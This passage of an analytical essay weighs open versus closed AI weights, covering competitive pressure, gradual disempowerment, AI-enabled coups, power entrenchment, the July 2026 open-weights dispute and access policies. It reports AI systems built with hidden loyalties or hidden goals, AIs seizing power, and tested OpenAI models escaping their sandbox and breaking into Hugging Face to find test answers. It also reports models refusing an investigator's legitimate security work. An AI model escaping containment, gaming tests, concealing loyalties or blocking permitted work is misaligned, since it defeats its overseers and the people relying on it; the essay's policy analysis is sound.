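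In this argument, having many competitors creates variation among AI systems and puts any company that rejects an effective AI it doesn't trust at a disadvantage. But unlike wild animals, AI systems spread because people choose to copy them. Customers could choose honest and obedient AI, just as breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the tame ones. This objection is strong where customers can recognise the traits they want, but weaker for deception that nobody notices, or for an AI that serves its owner well by harming others.

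Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose fully automated firms start with 1 percent of a market and grow 10 percent a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow 8 percent. The automated firms would take about 250 years to reach half the market. If the rates were 30 and 10 percent, they would take about 28 years. In either case, a tax that cancelled the advantage would stop the process, as long as every competitor had to pay it.

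### Failures without a single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which companies hand over more and more of their management to AI. Automated companies work faster and mostly trade with each other, so those that keep human managers lose business. Together, the automated companies pursue production so effectively that they eventually use up resources people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. This can happen without any single AI rebelling, and one company withdrawing wouldn't prevent it because another would take its place.

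Replacing human managers is the step that depends on competition, because a company without rivals could keep them and accept slower growth. Two companies might be enough to create competitive pressure, though more would add to it.

The main objection is that AI systems that truly served their owners would warn them of the coming disaster and help them negotiate a way out. On this view, Critch's story depends on AI failing to do what people want, and competition is only part of the cause. Critch can reply that each company's owners may understand the danger and still be unable to stop alone, as in any tragedy of the commons. Good advice would help them see the problem but would not enforce an agreement.

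*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry beyond companies. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Employers needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, those with power have less reason to consider everyone else. People could lose influence through many small changes, each convenient, and might be unable to win it back once they had little left to bargain with.

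Competition pushes firms and states to replace people, because those that keep people in slower or more expensive roles fall behind. But this argument depends less than Critch's on there being many actors, because a single government that no longer needed its citizens' work could also ignore them.

An important objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote and own property, and citizens who owned shares in AI companies could live from the profits. It is uncertain whether those rights would last, since today's pensioners live in societies that also depend on workers who expect to retire. Wide access to AI might help if it gave ordinary people a valuable asset of their own. Diffusion could therefore slow the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, even though it also intensifies competition.

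### Competition in the far future

The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to space colonisation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The colonists at the front of an expanding civilisation are there because their ancestors moved on quickly. Those who stop to conserve or enjoy what they find fall behind those who use it to launch more ships. After many generations, the front may consist of people or machines that care about little except reaching the next star.

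This requires many independent colonists and nobody to enforce property rights among them. A civilisation that expanded under common laws could protect the resources behind its frontier. The argument also depends on engineering assumptions that nobody can check. Ships cannot travel faster than light, and if burning more resources hardly increased their speed, colonists would lose little by conserving those resources.

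Competition for resources in space may become a practical problem sooner than it seems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they include races for these resources among the resulting challenges. They recommend starting work now on the law of such claims. Their timetable is speculative, but starting early has an advantage even if the timetable is wrong, because people can agree on fair rules more easily before anyone knows who would win.

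In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what would happen to happiness, art and love if beings without them outcompeted those that had them. Much of what people enjoy may have evolved because it once helped them survive or attract partners. In an economy of digital minds that could copy themselves, those that spent all their time working might crowd out the rest. In the worst case, the minds that remained might no longer be conscious, so nobody would benefit from what their civilisation produced.

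Unrestricted copying leads to harm here only if many independent minds compete, since a single group that no rival could displace could always choose a less efficient life. Carl Shulman, who has written on the long-term effects of AI, raises a strong objection. He argues that beings that want a happy future have just as much reason to grow and save as beings that want only to spread. They can work as hard as their rivals at first and enjoy the results later, so their values need not put them at much of a disadvantage. The objection fails if the competition never ends, or if living well itself makes a mind less efficient.

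Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single authority at the highest level that could prevent such competition everywhere. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. But an authority that could permanently suppress every harmful competitor would also have no rival able to replace it if it turned out to be cruel or mistaken.

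## Concentrated power as the other irreversible outcome, and access that can be revoked

One worry is that people who keep a powerful AI to themselves will use it to stay in power, and in the extreme case that no rival could replace them. The argument's sixth premise is that keeping a capability in few hands is less bad and easier to reverse than spreading it. This premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet had an AI powerful enough to keep its owner in power.

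### The asymmetry argument and the reply to it

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back afterwards. Someone who doesn't know whether open or closed is better should therefore start closed, which keeps both choices available. This argument doesn't assume that closed models are safer. The same reasoning supports leaving a forest standing until somebody has studied it.

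Critics reply that opening the model later is possible but far from assured. Whoever controls the model by then will decide, and they may gain the most from keeping it closed. A company profits from scarcity, and a government may want an advantage over its rivals or its own citizens. If the AI is powerful enough, it could also help its holders resist anyone who tries to make them share it. The public would then have no way to open the model, even though starting closed was meant to preserve that option.

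In the earlier worked example, publishing at once was worth 2.2 units to society, and waiting for a reliable test was worth 3.2. Suppose that, if the holder waits, there is a probability k that it entrenches itself and never shares the model, which would be a loss to society of L units. Waiting is then worth 3.2(1 − k) − kL, which is better than publishing only if k is below 1/(3.2 + L).

| Cost of entrenchment (L) | Waiting is better if its probability is below |
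|---|---|
| 0 (the public never gets the model, but suffers no other harm) | 31% |
| 10 (as bad as releasing a harmful model) | 7.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that publishing removes the danger of entrenchment altogether. If it only halves the danger, the limit in the middle row rises to 14 percent. For any model available in 2026, the true probability is surely tiny, because no company could use one to take over a country, and several competitors have similar models. The reply is therefore weak against a delay of a few months today, but much stronger against keeping the best AI closed indefinitely as it becomes more powerful.

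### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes how people who control such AI might take over a state. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that could replace these people would remove that check.

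One danger is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a crisis rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots might then carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually an army could buy weapons that obeyed the company's head. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought says today's versions are crude and easy to discover.

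A small group could also gain access to abilities that nobody else has. It might use them to hack a state's automated weapons, build its own in secret, or find legal ways to weaken courts and elections. It would not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

Safety measures can make exclusive access more likely. Forethought expects developers to withhold superhuman hacking and weapons-design abilities from the public, and perhaps from most of their own staff, while a chief executive or head of state demands unrestricted use. If everyone had these abilities, different groups could keep one another in check. Restricting them to protect the public from terrorists could therefore leave the public more vulnerable to leaders who still have access.

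Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent organisations, but does not conclude that developers should publish their weights. It also recommends checking models for secret loyalties and guarding the weights even against senior executives. It wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier, and governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

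Published weights would offer limited protection against concentrated power, because citizens with copies of a model could not match a group that ran millions of copies in its own data centres. Open models might help more with detecting secret loyalties in a company's AI. Forethought fears that auditors will miss these loyalties if their own AI is much weaker.

### Whether entrenched power would last

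Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, allies changed sides or a foreign power intervened. Forethought argues that AI could weaken each of these limits. A ruler could leave instructions for AI systems to follow indefinitely, replace even close allies with machines, and perhaps use a lead in AI to dominate other countries.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events fairly likely within our lifetimes could have extremely long-lasting effects. His examples include institutions enforced by advanced AI. These could outlast their founders because software does not age and operators could check each copy against the original. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks such concentration among the world's most pressing problems, although the organisation ranks AI systems seizing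 power for themselves even higher.

A regime could still change even if its software did not, because the ruler could have second thoughts or heirs could quarrel over what the original instructions meant. Permanent rule would also require several uncertain steps, including AI far more capable than today's, a successful seizure of power and the defeat of every foreign rival. This sequence may be unlikely, but its outcome would be very hard to reverse.

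| | Published weights | Entrenched power |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One decision by one developer | Many steps, such as replacing staff and weakening oversight |
| Speed | Copies spread within hours | Probably years of preparation, then perhaps a rapid seizure |
| Warning | Tests before release may reveal the danger | Centralisation is often visible, but secret loyalties may not be |
| Remedy beforehand | Test, delay or withhold | Rival suppliers, audits, courts and elections |
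| Remedy afterwards | Better defences and limits on compute, but no recall | Revolt, defection or foreign pressure, if the rulers still depend on people |

Publishing weights is certain to be irreversible, though it may do little harm. Concentration of power can be reversed during much of its development, while voters, courts and competitors can still act, but its last stage could leave nobody able to repair the damage. The sixth premise is therefore reasonable when a few competing companies hold a capability for some months under laws that still bind them, but not when one group holds a decisive capability for years and nobody outside can inspect what it does.

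### One project or several

Some proposals would go further and merge the leading Western efforts to build AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its authors call a rough research note, weighs the effects of doing so.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by being safer.

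It is unclear how merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China. Combining their chips could speed up development and give the merged project a longer lead, which would allow more time for a later pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the Western one. If politicians had founded the Western project to beat China, pausing it might also be politically harder, however large its lead.

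Power would become more concentrated. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best services to everyone else, and it would work more closely with the government. The founders could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid the project to pay for political lobbying. Forethought considers such rules a weaker check than competition because the project could abandon them without going out of business.

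A single project would have fewer systems to protect from thieves and more government help protecting them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier. If it became very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging developers into one would be good or bad, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This supports keeping several developers, which is quite different from giving everyone the weights. It also conflicts with the race models, in which a second developer creates more than half of the danger from racing. But the second developer also provides the first independent check on the leader, so merging down to one would replace the danger from racing with the danger from concentrated power.

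#### The argument from many AI systems

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about AI systems that seek power themselves, rather than about companies or states. They suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs remain, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might survive by forming alliances, as small states do.

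The argument depends on how many friendly systems are enough. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 26 percent. But the chance of at least three is only 7 percent, which is worse than relying on a single AI. If developers all use the same flawed training method, the systems may also fail together, making ten no safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that long wars between AIs could kill people who had no part in them. They still think, tentatively, that several AIs would be safer than one.

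They also offer a simple model of when one AI ends up alone. The leader needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later by a lag L and needs time D to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

A < L + D

If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defence is ready on day 18 and survives, but a rival 60 days behind does not. Diffusion shortens this lag, so it makes it more likely that several rivals survive, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an advantage. But if an attack takes days and rivals are months behind, modestly wider access would not save them.

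### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the American technology industry argued publicly about whether governments should restrict open models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged officials to avoid premature restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

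The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training it themselves or paying the highest prices. Open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider, they argue. They say competition would spread the gains more widely, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that outsiders could not inspect. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want thorough testing, and protections introduced in response to demonstrated harm.

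Scott Alexander, who is neutral on restrictions, argues at Astral Codex Ten that AI can truly belong to its user only if the weights are open, since a company can change the terms of a service at any time. He thinks people would still have other ways to stay free if AI became central to the economy, but fewer and harder ones.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression, and the most dangerous such model might never be published. His lesser fear is misuse by criminals and terrorists. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop them, because few of them operate as legitimate American companies.

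Amodei instead asked for limits on chip exports and industrial-scale distillation, which he called for again in September, and for action against chip smuggling. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. To work fully, the tests would have to include China, which he thinks may agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

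The two sides therefore disagree less than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a general ban, favour testing and accept legal action against unlawful copying, though the signatories defend distillation as a normal technique. The two sides differ over whether protections should wait for demonstrated harm and whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Both also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that open models can increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Cloud companies earn money by hosting these models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on them. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so signing committed them to little.

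Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies but says this was never his goal. His own measures would also help Anthropic, because limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Large companies can also afford mandatory tests more easily, though he favours exempting less capable models made by start-ups and universities. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

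### Whether broad access helps defenders against hacking

Supporters of open models often cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. The attackers were OpenAI models that the company was testing with guardrails switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The models found an unknown flaw in the only program connecting their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

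Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, for its investigation after Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that those models' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With AI's help, the team did in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, no passwords or attack data left the company.

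The programmer Simon Willison called this incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The incident also shows that keeping weights closed does not by itself prevent an attack. But we cannot tell from one investigation how many extra attacks open models cause. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later acknowledged that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

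A provider could have offered investigators a less restricted closed model in advance. That would have prevented the refusals, but the company would still have had to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outsider.

In theory, better tools can favour either side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. Suppose defenders have fixed 10 of a program's 100 flaws, and an attacker finds one of the 100 at random. The attack works 90 percent of the time. If a better tool lets both sides find ten times as many flaws, the attacker finds 10, but the defenders fix all 100 and no attack works.

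This result assumes that everyone installs the repairs. If a hospital has installed only half of them, an attacker who knows ten flaws will find at least one unrepaired more than 99 percent of the time. The same tool can therefore make a neglected hospital less safe even as it protects a well-run company.

Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120, while most other models succeeded with fewer than 15. Companies with access to the strongest models could therefore find flaws that most attackers' tools would miss. For hacking, the evidence favours giving software makers early access, then widening it as repairs reach users.

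### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei expects a stronger advantage for attackers in biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development.

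Alexander is less worried, partly because classic agents such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum do not spread from person to person the way a pandemic virus does. That is a good reason to expect most attacks to stay small, but it does not apply to the contagious viruses that concern Amodei. Amodei's claim is also a forecast, and he wants tests to settle it before each release.

Broad access helps fewer defenders in biology than in computer security. Everyone who owns a computer has to defend it, but relatively few laboratories develop vaccines or study dangerous viruses. A provider can check who they are, so most of them could use a restricted model through a service. The restriction would mainly harm researchers whom the provider wrongly refuses or who live in countries it does not serve. The case for holding back weights is therefore stronger in biology than in computer security, even though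 the evidence about what the models can do is still limited.

### Defensive technology and controls in chips

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid both widespread danger and central control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, because good defences let people stay safe without a powerful authority deciding who is dangerous. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet light that stop germs spreading indoors, early detection of new diseases, and software proven free of certain errors.

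Like the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, these defences work whether AI is open or closed. Air filters also work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. But fitting ventilation in millions of buildings takes many years, so a developer cannot count on these defences being ready before a particular release.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits on access can increase danger if users have no supervised alternative. Users may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models running where nobody can monitor them. American prosecutors, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

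These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't show that evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent. An employee using a forbidden chatbot is very different from a terrorist obtaining a dangerous model. Gomes is more convincing about dependence. Only 39 countries host major public cloud regions, and the United States and China have nearly as many regions with AI chips as the rest of the world combined. Without open weights, many poorer countries would have to send their data abroad or go without advanced AI.

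Gomes proposes moving control from the weights to the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and regularly confirm their compliance with the rules. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. Several states could set the rules together, and an international body could do work similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors.

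If this worked, governments could stop people from running a dangerous model even though they still had the file. But chips already in use would remain outside the rules for years. Most of today's secure computing systems that could enforce the rules run on ordinary processors, and in one comparison AI chips ran models about 12 times faster than those processors on average. A model that only approved machines can run is also no longer open in the usual sense. Whoever sets the rules for the chips would have great power, and so would need the same checks as a closed developer.

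### Middle courses

Several proposals would give more people the benefits of powerful AI while keeping some ability to withdraw access. They differ in who can withdraw it, who can restrain the use of that power, and how soon rivals make withdrawing access pointless.

| Course | Who can revoke access | Who checks the revoker | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted defenders | The developer or its government | Mostly rivals and public criticism, unless users have a right of appeal | Until others offer a similar model |
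| Staged release | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Outside testers, if the developer admits them | No longer than the lead over rivals |
| Tiers by tested capability | A regulator or the developer, except in the open tier | Courts and independent testers, where the law provides them | Until someone outside the rules publishes a similar model |
| Scheduled release | The developer before the date, nobody afterwards | Whoever can enforce the promise to publish | Until the date, or until rivals publish |
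| Shared political control | An agreed number of governments or institutions | The other members | While members control the chips or keep their lead |

#### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was a programme of this kind. OpenAI and then an open model matched its best-known result within months. Such a programme can therefore give defenders a head start, but it cannot keep a capability scarce for long.

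Anthropic chose the participants, and the American government later showed that it could end access to the newer Mythos 5 for everyone at once. Both decisions affected organisations that had done nothing wrong. A fairer programme would publish its criteria, let independent reviewers hear appeals, and make emergency suspensions expire unless someone outside the company or ministry renewed them. It could also approve incident investigators in advance, so that they were not refused during an attack.

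Vetted access somewhat limits the concentration of power, because several independent organisations learn what the model can do. Forethought similarly advises sharing capabilities with several stakeholders. Vetted access would help less if the developer chose only its friends and customers, or gave the chosen organisations a weaker version than its executives used.

#### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in steps and stop if it sees harm. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse in between. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University announced that they had reproduced the largest version, so OpenAI already had less control over the last stage.

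Today a developer might begin with vetted users, then sell access to the public, and finally publish the weights. Only publishing the weights is irreversible, so the developer should require the most evidence before doing it. The developer learns little from the earlier stages about people who remove the guardrails, so it also needs to test deliberately altered versions of the model, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends.

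#### Tiers by tested capability

Under a tiered system, the results of safety tests decide how widely a developer may share each model. Özcan and colleagues propose that models become more open as developers show that people can manage the risks. A weak model could be open, while one that gave real help with biological weapons might be available only to approved laboratories. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence in 2024 to justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. A tiered system fits that advice because it would restrict only models that crossed a threshold in testing.

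Developers should not decide alone which tier their models belong in. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Amodei's mandatory tests would let outsiders decide, but whoever ran the tests could favour large companies or block a model for political reasons. Publishing the results and allowing developers to challenge them in court would make either harder.

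Tiers should also change over time. As software makers repair old flaws, a model that once needed restricting may become safe to publish. The asymmetry argument implies that a model whose safety is in doubt belongs in the more restricted tier until new tests resolve the doubt.

#### Scheduled release

A developer could promise to publish each model's weights after a fixed time unless tests find a serious danger. xAI has done something similar without a binding schedule, publishing the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling the newer Grok 4. A schedule would address the fear that developers will postpone release indefinitely, because they would need a reason to keep a model closed.

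How much this achieves depends on the length of the delay. At the rate of progress that Lyptus Research measured, a model published a year late could handle hacking tasks about a quarter as long as those the newest model could handle. The public would get useful tools and some independence from the companies, but the companies would keep most of their advantage. A shorter delay would reduce that advantage and leave defenders less time.

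A promise to publish a model's weights is unreliable unless someone can enforce it. An independent trustee could hold the weights and release them on the promised date, but it would need excellent security because thieves would target it. If the developer alone decides which models fall under the exception for dangerous ones, it can postpone publication forever, so outside testers should make that decision.

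#### Shared political control

Several governments or institutions could together control a few systems that serve many people. How many of them must agree affects how easily the arrangement fails. Suppose three members each have an independent 10 percent chance of acting in bad faith, either by ordering a needless shutdown or by blocking a necessary one.

| Members needed for a shutdown | Chance of a needless shutdown | Chance that members block a necessary one |
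|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

One vote should be enough to shut a system down if a late shutdown could be catastrophic and a needless one would only interrupt service for a few days. If hospitals and power grids depend on the system, requiring two votes may be better. The members could also let any one of them suspend a system briefly but require a majority to keep it off.

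Buterin suggested a related safeguard in 2025, as a fallback if milder measures failed. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same permission would apply to every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running. However, the bodies' members would be reluctant to stop one dangerous system if they had to stop all the others.

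Members with opposing interests are less likely to conspire against everyone else, but they find it harder to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Members from a single alliance could agree more easily, but they would leave out the rival most likely to build its own system. Their control would last only as long as their lead, unless they could limit that rival's supply of chips.
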